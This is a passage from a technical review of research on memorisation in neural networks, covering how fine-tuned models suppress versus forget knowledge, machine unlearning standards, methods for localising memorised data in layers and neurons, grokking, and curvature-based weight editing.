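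Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models used this information. They put deleted expansions in the context and measured how well a model predicted an allowed continuation. Its predictions stayed close to the best possible until the internal states began to change. The model therefore still used its knowledge of the deleted expansions to interpret text, although it no longer produced them.

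The researchers attribute the two speeds to different kinds of parameter change. Each Adam step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. While the gradient keeps the same sign, the parameter moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. Later, the updates are mostly random and partly cancel, so it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. Halving the learning rate should double the time to suppression and quadruple the time until the internal representations are lost. Experiments with three learning rates agreed with this prediction.

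They found a similar separation in a model with about 34 million parameters that had learned English and French and was then trained only on English. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. When they resumed training on both languages from step 100, the model recovered French almost immediately, but from step 1,000 or later it needed almost as much training as a model trained only on English.

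The English-only model learned French faster than a model with random parameters, because the languages share some structure. Compared with the random model, the fine-tuned model would therefore have appeared to retain French even if it had retained only English.

Slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is gone. In the grammar experiment, relearning began to take longer while the probe could still read the deleted expansions almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had made these expansions less and less probable, and retraining had to undo that first. From the latest checkpoint, expansions at three of the four levels took longer to relearn than an untrained network needed to learn them, so the saving was negative.

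The relearning test in the grammar used one run, and the language experiments used one fine-tuning run per language. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models on particular code-formatting styles and found similar separations only in some cases.

### Memories that reappear

Training on other data can also bring back memorised passages. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that complex sequences which occur only once in the training data can seem forgotten and later reappear. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports the same for email addresses. Researchers could extract some addresses at one checkpoint, but not at the next, and then could extract them again later, when the new training data shared short runs of tokens with them. Models kept losing and gaining memorised addresses throughout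 training, so which checkpoint is released partly determines which addresses a user could extract.

Some of these returns may have simpler explanations than a hidden memory. The result of a yes-or-no extraction test can change after a tiny change in probability, and overlapping text might teach the model part of the address again. Tracking each address's probability would help identify the first case. To check for the second, researchers could train a model on the same later data but without the original address, and see whether it also produces the address.

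### Whether unlearning erases or suppresses

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of chosen training data from a model that has already trained on them. By the strictest standard, the result should match a model that never trained on the data. If $S$ is the full training set, $F$ the part to remove, $\mathcal{A}$ the training algorithm and $U$ the unlearning method, this requires

$$U(\mathcal{A}(S),F)\overset{d}{=}\mathcal{A}(S\setminus F)$$

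where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides produce the same models with the same probabilities. Retraining without $F$ meets the standard automatically but costs about as much as the original training. Researchers can test a cheaper method by comparing its result with a few retrained models on outputs, membership inference, probes and relearning speed.

Tests of outputs alone are much weaker. They typically check whether the model still recites a text or answers questions about it. A model would pass such a test if a filter blocked its answers, even though its parameters were unchanged.

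A very low score can be a sign that the unlearning method has failed. Suppose models that never saw a set of records answer 30% of the questions about them correctly, using general knowledge. If the unlearned model answers only 2% correctly, the method has probably taught it to avoid the right answers, and someone who noticed this could work out which records the developer tried to remove.

Near-duplicates also cause the same problem for the strict standard as for the counterfactual score. If a developer removes only one of several copies of a text, the unlearned model could meet the standard and still recite the text, which would not satisfy the person who asked for its removal.

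There is evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in place. In earlier studies cited by Luo and colleagues, including a 2024 study of unlearning tests by Lynch and colleagues, researchers recovered suppressed abilities with other prompts or found them in internal representations. Luo and colleagues suggest that such models have changed their behaviour but have not yet trained long enough to lose the representations behind the suppressed abilities.

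This is plausible, but their experiments used ordinary fine-tuning rather than methods designed for unlearning. They also involved a whole language or a large set of grammar rules, and a single person's record might behave differently. After 100 steps of English-only training, their bilingual model would pass a test that only checks whether it writes French, but fail one that compares how fast it relearns French with how fast a model that never saw French learns it. After 1,000 steps, it would come much closer to passing both.

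Some training settings affected how long the hidden representations lasted without changing how quickly the behaviour disappeared. In the grammar experiment, weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, could make the representations disappear sooner, while a strong enough pull towards the original parameters preserved the representations for the whole run. Unlearning methods that keep a model close to its original parameters to protect its other abilities may therefore also protect the knowledge they are supposed to remove.

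## Finding where memorised data is stored

A developer who wants to erase a memorised passage without damaging the rest of a model needs to know which parameters to change. Localisation is the search for the layers, neurons or weights on which a behaviour depends. Different researchers have concluded that memorised data is stored in a network's final layers, its lower layers, its upper attention blocks, or a few neurons scattered throughout.

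Most of the work on language concerns transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers, from lowest to highest. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel and can draw on different tokens.

### The procedure

Localisation studies differ in detail, but a complete one has five steps:

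1. Label examples as memorised, using one of the measures described above.
2. Choose non-memorised examples that match them in length, subject, repetition and, as far as possible, how well the model predicts them.
3. Score each component by how much the memorised output depends on it.
4. Change the highest-scoring components and check whether the model loses the memorised examples.
5. Check what else the model loses, including other memorised examples, and repeat the test on components chosen in another way.

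There are three common ways to score a component. Gradients show how much the loss on an example would change if each weight changed slightly. One calculation covers every weight, so this takes little compute, but it doesn't show the effect of a large change. The gradients are also close to zero everywhere if the model predicts the example almost perfectly.

In ablation, researchers disable a component and measure the effect on the model's output. This is more direct but slow, because the model has to run again for every component. If a researcher sets a component's output to zero, later layers may receive values unlike any they received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore substitute the component's average output.

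Activation replacement, usually called activation patching, compares two runs of a model. In the first, the model reproduces a memorised passage from its true prefix. In the second, a changed word in the prefix stops the model from reproducing the passage. The researcher copies one component's activation from the first run into the second. If the model then reproduces the passage, that activation carried information needed to do so.

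The matched examples matter as much as the scoring method. Suppose disabling a head lowers the log-probability of a memorised passage by 12 and that of a similar non-memorised passage by 10. Most of the effect is then general damage, and only the difference of 2 is evidence that the head is involved in memorisation.

### Scattered neurons in image classifiers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested a common belief that image classifiers memorise in their last few layers. They trace this belief partly to 2021 work by Baldock and colleagues, who looked for the earliest layer from which a simple nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the network's answer. For mislabelled images, this was one of the final layers. But that method finds where the answer can first be predicted, and the network may have used information from much earlier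 layers to produce it.

Maini and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in three data sets, trained three kinds of network on them, and gathered three lines of evidence. They first measured how much the mislabelled and correctly labelled images contributed to the gradient in each layer, and found that no layer stood out. The mislabelled images contributed about as much in total as the correctly labelled ones, although there were only a ninth as many, and the two contributions pointed in nearly opposite directions.

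This is weak evidence about location. The researchers note that the combined gradient was much smaller than either part, which can only happen if the two parts are nearly equal and opposite. We would therefore expect this pattern in any layer where the parts almost balance, whatever the layer stores.

The researchers next took a fully trained network and replaced the weights of one layer with those from an earlier checkpoint. Networks typically learned the mislabelled images late in training, but resetting a final layer to a checkpoint from before they had learned them had little effect on accuracy for those images. Resetting some layers did lower it, but which ones depended on the network, and resetting them also lowered accuracy for correctly labelled images.

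The third line of evidence is the most persuasive. The researchers reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The retrained layer had not been trained on those images since its reset, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce the labels.

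Low accuracy on the mislabelled images after retraining a layer would not have shown that the layer was essential. There are many ways to fit the correctly labelled images, and retraining may find one that no longer works with the rest of the network. When one layer of a network trained on handwritten digits was retrained, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% and then fell below 10% by the end.

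Maini and colleagues then looked for memorisation in individual neurons. For each image, they repeatedly disabled the neuron that most affected the network's answer for that image and least affected its answers for other images, until the answer changed. In a convolutional network, they disabled whole channels, each of which contains the responses of one filter across the image. On average, they had to disable 5.1 neurons or channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Fewer than ten were enough for over 90% of the mislabelled images. The disabled neurons were spread over several layers, in much the same way for both groups.

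The number may be small partly because the network gives these answers by small margins. If a picture of a horse is labelled "ship", most of what the network has learned about horses counts against that label, so slight damage to the network may be enough to change its answer. The same knowledge supports the answer when a horse is labelled correctly. A fairer comparison would use correctly labelled images that the network classifies by equally small margins.

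### Choosing where a network memorises

The same researchers also tried to choose in advance where the network would store memorised data. Ordinary dropout disables random neurons at each training step. In their version, example-tied dropout, some neurons in each layer are always active, and every training image also has its own small set of extra neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that image. They hoped the network would learn shared patterns in the permanent neurons and store exceptions in the extra ones. After training, they disabled all the extra neurons.

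| Data set | Accuracy on mislabelled training images | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Accuracy on the mislabelled images means how often a network gave them the wrong labels from training. It fell far below the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the networks now recognised what the images really showed. With ordinary dropout at a comparable level, a network still gave 99.5% of the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images their wrong labels.

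The method also reduced accuracy on correctly labelled training images. Most of the images it affected were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original data set, so the method removes useful exceptions along with errors. The separation depends on how many neurons are permanent. When the researchers raised the share from 10% to 60%, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 93.0% on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, but also from 2.9% to 4.9% on mislabelled ones.

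These results show that a developer can design training so that a network stores memorised data in a chosen place. They don't show where an ordinary network stores it, and the method can't help with a model that is already trained.

### Lower layers or upper layers

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied a GPT-Neo model with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. They compared 442 passages whose last 50 tokens the model completed exactly with 12,422 passages on which it made an error within the first 11 tokens. For the memorised passages, the gradients were concentrated more in the lower layers. (One figure caption states the opposite of the abstract on this point.)

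Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attended mostly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and token frequency. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking it up. But they measured this attention on all their passages, memorised or not, so the head may just pick out rare words in any text.

They checked the localisation by fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, training the model to assign lower probability to the memorised passages and keep its other outputs the same. This removed more of the memorised text than fine-tuning every weight, and did less damage to the other outputs. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. However, small changes to the weights with the largest gradients affect the output most by definition, so fine-tuning them should work better than fine-tuning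 random weights even if the passages are stored elsewhere. They also tried activation patching, which identified other components.

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached a different conclusion by disabling attention in one layer at a time. They did this by forcing each token to attend only to itself, because setting an attention block's output to zero made the models produce gibberish. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, on passages that the models could recite.

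When Menta and colleagues disabled attention in the last quarter of the layers, the models recited much less memorised data but scored almost as well as before on general tests. When they disabled it in an early layer, recitation almost disappeared too, but scores fell to chance. They conclude that memorisation depends mainly on attention in the upper layers. The effect was weaker in larger models.

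A recitation is much easier to disrupt than an answer to a multiple-choice question. If each token has a 98% chance of staying correct after the intervention, a 50-token passage is recited correctly only about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$), while performance on the general tests may hardly change. Menta and colleagues also counted individual matching tokens, but one wrong token changes the context for every later token. To test whether the upper layers matter specifically for memorised text, researchers could check how often the same intervention changes the model's 50-token continuations of ordinary text.

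Their mathematical argument has a similar gap. They derive upper limits on how far disabling attention can change a model's internal state, and these limits suggest larger changes when attention is disabled in a lower layer. But an upper limit doesn't show how large the actual change is, or whether it affects memorised text more than other text.

### The answer varies with the task

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, extended the mislabelling experiment from images to text. They changed 15% of the training labels for 12 classification tasks and fine-tuned four small 12-layer language models on these tasks. Then they replaced layers of these models with the corresponding layers from models trained on the correct labels.

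Replacing a single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In two tasks studied closely, undoing all of it required replacing 7 to 10 consecutive layers. Early layers mattered more overall, but the pattern depended on the task. Early layers were the most important for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, while deeper layers played a larger part in topic classification. The tasks ranked similarly across the four models, with an average correlation of 0.85.

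Memorisation tended to occur deeper in the network on tasks where the models generalised better. The correlation was between 0.54 and 0.75, depending on how the researchers measured depth and generalisation.

At each layer, they also measured where the mislabelled examples lay between the average internal state for their original class and the average for their new class. The examples moved gradually from the original class to the new one over successive layers. Replacing early layers stopped the examples before they had moved far, which helps to explain why it was so effective. An early layer may therefore have a large effect because of its position rather than because it stores more.

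### How far the definitions explain the conflict

| Study | What counted as memorised | Test | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldock and colleagues | Mislabelled images | Earliest layer from which the answer is readable | Final layers |
| Maini and colleagues | Mislabelled images | Resetting and retraining layers, disabling neurons | A few neurons in many layers |
| Dankers and Titov | Mislabelled texts | Replacing and retraining layers, gradients, probes | Many layers, often early ones |
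| Stoehr and colleagues | Exact 50-token continuations | Gradients | Mainly lower layers |
| Menta and colleagues | Exact 32- or 50-token continuations | Disabling attention | Upper attention blocks |

Storing one wrong label is very different from storing 50 tokens in order, so we shouldn't expect the two to involve the same layers. But different definitions of memorisation explain only part of the disagreement, because Baldock and Maini both studied mislabelled images and came to opposite conclusions. The two studies that intervened on mislabelled examples agree fairly well, even though one used images and the other text.

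Stoehr et al. and Menta et al. used almost the same definition of memorisation, and both studied GPT-Neo models. The two studies differ mainly in their tests. Menta et al. also found that recitation depends on the early layers, but they did not attribute memorisation to those layers because disabling them also destroyed the model's other abilities. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Stoehr et al., since a model may need its early layers to recognise a passage and its later layers to produce the exact tokens.

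### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Another possibility is that these studies mixed several kinds of memorised text. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the sequences that Pythia models could complete from their first 32 tokens into three categories:

- **Recitation** covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and religious texts.
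- **Reconstruction** covers sequences that follow a simple template, either repeating a phrase or counting upwards. A model could complete these without having seen them.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, so these sequences are neither common nor obviously predictable.

The researchers chose six copies because the perplexity of memorised and non-memorised sequences differed most at that number. Recitation was always the largest category. Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% of the memorised sequences in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. To test whether the categories were useful, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each category to predict which sequences Pythia would memorise. Together, these statistical models predicted memorisation better than a single model for all sequences.

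Recollection is defined only as what the other two rules leave out, so it includes any sequences they wrongly miss. Many of its sequences were legal or religious texts, which one would expect to be common. The researchers suspect that the model had seen many versions of these texts with small differences in translation or numbering. If so, an exact count would miss the near-copies, and ordinary repetition would look like memorisation from a few exposures.

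### Guessing and recall

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these categories correspond to different processes inside the model. For each sequence, they recorded how strongly every token attended to every earlier one in each layer of three Pythia models. They treated the results as images and trained small image classifiers to predict each sequence's category from these images. The classifiers should succeed if the categories involve different patterns of attention.

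They compared 54 ways of dividing the sequences by the F1 score of whichever category the classifiers recognised worst. The division into non-memorised, recited, reconstructed and recollected sequences scored 64.7%. The best division had three categories and scored 89.0%:

- non-memorised sequences;
- guessed sequences, where the beginning largely determines the ending, for example because it repeats much of the same text;
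- recalled sequences, which are all the other memorised ones.

Most of the improvement came from no longer separating sequences by their number of copies. A division that kept the original rule for reconstruction and merged all other memorised sequences scored 87.7%.

Dentan and colleagues then traced which layers the classifiers relied on. For guessed sequences, the classifiers relied mainly on lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of 36 in the largest model. For recalled sequences, they relied on the top layers, where tokens attended to those just before them. This could reconcile the earlier studies. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr's data set were code, much of which is predictable because of its strict syntax. The lower layers may therefore have stood out in Stoehr's study because many of the passages could be guessed. Menta had reduced recitation in the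 same top layers that matter for recall.

But the classifiers may have detected features of the text rather than memorisation. If the ending of a passage repeats its beginning, matching tokens will often attend to each other, which produces diagonal stripes whether or not the model memorised the passage. A better control would use passages that are just as repetitive but that the model can't complete. The researchers also didn't disable any layers, so they don't know whether the patterns cause the recitation.

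They suggest that memorisation after only a few exposures may be an illusion, because the classifiers often confused recollected sequences with the other categories. The classifiers' errors alone don't establish this. A model could store rare and common passages differently, or learn them at different speeds, and still use the same attention pattern to reproduce both. The classifiers also had no access to the feed-forward blocks. The label "guessed" is based on overlap within the text, not on a test on unseen text, so a guessed passage may also be stored.

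### Comparing model families

Nearly all these results for language come from a few families of small models, so they may not apply to others. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared six families of models with known training data and up to 32 billion parameters. These included Pythia, three generations of OLMo, and StarCoder, which was trained on code.

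One study replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average output of the other heads in the same layer, and measured how much of a memorised sequence the model still produced. For each sequence, it listed the 20% of heads that mattered most. (The printed scoring formula gives the highest score to a head whose replacement changes nothing, so it presumably contains a misprint.)

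The lists were similar for sequences of the same kind of text, such as code or legal documents. In the largest Pythia model, the lists for two such sequences overlapped by 68% on average, compared with 15% for sequences of different kinds and 11% for random lists. A small number of heads, about 1.4% in the largest OLMo 3 model, were important for every kind of text tested.

Important heads were distributed across layers in a similar way in models of the same family, even models of different sizes, but the distribution varied between families. In Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B, the heads that mattered for many kinds of text were mostly in the early to middle layers, though OLMo 2 also had a number of them in later layers. So a researcher who finds memorisation-related heads in Pythia can't assume that another family will have them in the same layers.

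Chen and colleagues used only memorised sequences in their ablation experiment, so it can't confirm their suggestion that the widely shared heads may be specific to memorisation. A head that a model needs for writing any kind of text would also appear on every list.

The same study gives another reason for caution about upper layers. When the researchers decoded each layer's internal state as if it were the final one, the probability of the model's next token rose sharply in the later layers for both memorised and non-memorised sequences. The probability was higher for memorised sequences, but the late rise seems to be part of how these models produce any output.

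### Testing a localisation method

Localisation methods, like measures of memorisation, are best tested on cases where researchers know the answer. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks by Chang, Thomason and Jia. INJ (injection) tests whether a method can find information whose location in the model is known. DEL (deletion) tests whether removing the neurons that a method selects makes the model forget text that it memorised by itself.

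Each benchmark makes up for a weakness in the other. In INJ, the right answer is known because researchers choose where the data is stored, but a model may store data differently in ordinary training. DEL uses naturally memorised text, but nobody knows which neurons store it, and removing a neuron that merely helps to produce the output also counts as a success.

The methods could find neurons that contributed to memorisation, but removing them often affected other memorised sequences too. A researcher who checks only the target passage and a few general tests would miss this. To claim that certain neurons store a particular passage, she also needs to show that the model can still reproduce, without them, other passages it had memorised equally well.

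Dankers and Titov built a similar control into their study. They fine-tuned whole models on one task, but only two of the 12 layers on a second task, which included some wrong labels. They then checked whether each localisation method ranked one of those two layers first. Methods that replace or retrain layers almost always did. Methods that use gradients or probes did so only slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and for Pythia the gradient methods were hardly better than chance.

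This is a good reason not to rely on gradients alone, although the control favours the methods that change whole layers, because all the memorisation was contained in two whole layers. These methods may be less accurate when memorisation is spread over ten layers.

### Important components and stored data

Even a method that passes these tests may show only that a model needs a component to produce the memorised output. A language model couldn't recite anything without its output layer, but that doesn't mean the output layer stores every passage the model has memorised. Similarly, an attention head may be essential because it detects the prefix or passes on information stored elsewhere.

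Disabling components one at a time can also make important ones seem unimportant. If two components each hold enough information to produce a passage, disabling either one will have little effect. Such redundancy may be common, since most layers in the retraining experiments on images were dispensable when tested one at a time. Researchers can look for it by disabling components in groups, though the number of possible groups quickly becomes too large to test them all.

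A related problem is that a probe may find a memorised name in a layer that received it from an earlier layer and plays no part in storing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

Successfully editing a fact doesn't show where it was stored either. Dankers and Titov cite Hase and colleagues, who found that whether an edit to a fact in a language model succeeded was unrelated to whether it changed the layers selected by a localisation method. A developer may be able to overwrite an answer in a later layer while the original fact remains in an earlier one.

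For a more direct test, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same model, one with a passage and one without it, and transfer the suspected weights from the first copy to the second. If the second copy can then reproduce the passage, those weights contain the information it was missing. If it can't, the weights may still hold part of the passage in a form that only the first copy's other layers can use.

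## Explaining and removing memorised behaviour

Localisation can identify the weights a network needs to recite a passage, but it doesn't explain how they produce the passage or how memorised data differs from general rules stored in the same weights. Researchers have come closest to explaining this in small networks trained on artificial tasks, because they can work out the network's entire solution.

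### A network that memorises sums and then learns to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs before rising to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is an example of grokking.

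The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It converts each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of each possible answer $c$. Its score for $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a fitted weight. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With only one frequency $k$, the best wrong answer would have a cosine of 0.998, so the network would barely prefer the right one. It uses five frequencies, whose waves agree at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Removing any one of the five from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

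Knowing the algorithm allowed the researchers to define two progress measures, which they calculated throughout training:

- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums after removing the five frequencies from the outputs. Memorised answers should mostly survive this, because they should be spread over all frequencies. Answers that come from the rule should not.
- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything except the five frequencies. It is low only if the rule works.

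| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the second phase, the training and test losses stayed flat, but the rising excluded loss shows that the network was relying less on memorised answers and more on the rule. Test accuracy jumped only in the third phase, when the network lost what remained of the memorised solution. Counting forgetting events would have missed this kind of forgetting, because the network continued to get the training sums right.

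Weight decay seems to drive the change, since the rule needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Barez and colleagues describe 2023 work by Varma and colleagues that explains grokking as a competition between the two solutions. Memorising more sums takes larger weights, while the rule needs the same weights however many sums there are, so a small training set favours memorisation. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising when trained further on a small enough set of examples.

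Researchers can apply the progress measures to earlier checkpoints only after they understand the finished network. Excluded loss also treats everything outside the five final frequencies as memorisation, so it would have counted a general method as memorisation if the network had briefly used one based on other frequencies. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures are specific to this task and cannot predict when a network will grok.

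### Storing examples or storing features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied how a network arranges memorised examples internally. Their network compresses 10,000 input numbers, called features, into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature is zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical example has about ten active features. Because the internal state $h$ has only two numbers, the researchers could draw every example and every feature as a point on a plane.

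With a small training set, the training examples formed a regular polygon and the features were scattered without any obvious order. With a large training set, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. To measure this change, the researchers calculated how much of the internal space each training example has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

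Here $h_i$ is the internal state for example $i$, and $\hat h_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. If ten examples are evenly spaced around a circle, each has 2/10 = 0.2 of a dimension. The same formula works for features, so the researchers could see when a network switched from storing examples to storing features. Between these two stages, the arrangement was messy, and adding training data raised the test loss before lowering it.

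Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the three regimes, but his networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn general features instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. His networks began to learn general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, regardless of the amount of weight decay. In another experiment, he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000. The network stored that example in place of one of the five general features, so repetition can cause memorisation even when there is enough data to generalise.

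In both settings, researchers can separate the memorising and generalising parts of a network because they know the rule or features it could have learned. Nobody can list all the general patterns in a language model. A matched comparison estimates how much these patterns contribute to the model's output, but does not identify them inside the model. The toy networks are also deliberately extreme, and Henighan and colleagues leave open whether real models store examples in a similar way.

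### Sorting a language model's weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorisation from general ability in a language model without first working out the model's rules. They used the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

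Earlier studies linked memorised examples to high curvature, because a small change in the weights can destroy a memorised answer. Averaging curvature over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose we measure curvature on 1,000 texts. One direction in the weights affects a grammatical rule and has a curvature of 1 for every text. Another affects only one memorised passage, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other texts. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1, so the direction for the shared rule ranks above the one for the memorised passage.

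The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC to calculate the average curvature, then edited the weights:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For a weight matrix $W$, record the activations $a$ that enter it and the gradients $g$ at its output.
2. Calculate the averages $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$.
3. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$, which are the separate directions in which activations and gradients vary. Their eigenvalues, $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, measure the strength of each direction.
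4. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, $W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top$. Each component has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

If the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for the gradients and 4 and 1 for the activations, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, so keeping 60% of it means keeping only the first component.

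The researchers used this 60% setting for two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B. They used some memorised examples to choose the layers, but didn't need any to calculate the edit.

They tested the edit on training passages whose last 48 tokens the model could recite, and on historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could complete. They compared it with two other edits. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to disable. The other, based on singular value decomposition (SVD), removes the weakest directions in a matrix without using any data. In the table, a near match is an output that differs from the original in at most a quarter of its tokens.

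| Edit | Passages: exact | Passages: near | Quotations: exact | Quotations: near | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 19.04 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |

All three edits suppressed the training passages, but BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact. This may be partly because the quotations had shorter endings to complete. If errors were equally likely at every token, a model that recites 6% of 48-token endings would complete about 63% of eight-token endings, close to BalancedSubnet's 60%. By the same calculation, the curvature edit should have left 57% of the quotations, but it left only 16.1%.

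SVD did nearly as well as the curvature edit on this model, so these results alone do not show that the edit works because of curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the weakest directions may also tend to have low curvature. A smaller model with a billion parameters still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after SVD, with similar perplexity. Removing random components until perplexity rises by the same amount would be another useful control, because long recitations are easy to disrupt.

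The researchers also edited an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, so they knew which images it had memorised. After the edit, the classifier assigned the wrong training label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the edit clearly did more than cause general damage.

### What the curvature edit does to other abilities

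The curvature edit affected some of the language model's abilities much more than others.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It also lost rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. (The researchers ordered these facts only roughly by frequency, using results from a different model.)

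These results could mean that the model memorised its arithmetic, but Merullo and colleagues also consider that arithmetic may need precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Average curvature can't distinguish these explanations, because it depends on how often the text in the sample uses a component. Components that apply a general rule for a rare language could therefore rank near the bottom, well below those that recite a licence found in thousands of documents. The edit removes rarely used structure, only some of which is memorised text.

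### Why some sequences need repetition

Eichin and colleagues studied how memorisation develops during training and found that training on other data weakens a model's memory of frequently repeated sequences but hardly affects its memory of rare ones (see the discussion of forgetting). They also simulated training on each sequence itself and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the direction that would lower the loss on that sequence. The cosine averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised sequences with more than five copies, about 0.25 for those with fewer, and about 0.18 for sequences the model had not memorised.

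A repeated sequence is therefore relatively easy for a Pythia model to learn, but it needs more maintenance. Weight decay erodes it too, much as it removed the memorised sums in the grokking experiment. Most of this erosion happens in the lowest layers. The erosion is weaker in larger models, which may help explain why they forget less.

To test this account, the researchers used the new measurements to predict which sequences the final model would recite. At step 10,000 of training Pythia 1B, predictions from loss alone were 84.4% accurate, and adding the measurements raised accuracy to 90.6%, a difference of only eight sequences out of 128. The gain was larger in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, where accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%.

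Setting to zero the weights that had contributed most to learning the 64 memorised sequences stopped Pythia 1B reciting any of them. This disabled about 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings and raised the loss on non-memorised text by less than 0.1 per token. The input embeddings had received the largest updates during training, but disabling weights there damaged general performance as well as recitation. Large updates during training are therefore not enough to show where a model stores a passage.

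This is strong evidence that the selected weights matter for reciting these 64 sequences, but the researchers used the same sequences to choose the weights. They would need to test other memorised sequences to find out whether the weights are specific to these passages or support recitation in general. A small rise in loss can also matter over a long passage. An increase of 0.1 per token makes a 32-token passage about 25 times less likely under random sampling.

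Disabling a single attention head in the first layer had a similar effect. The model could then recite only six of the 64 sequences, but its loss on other text rose by about 0.25 per token. The researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

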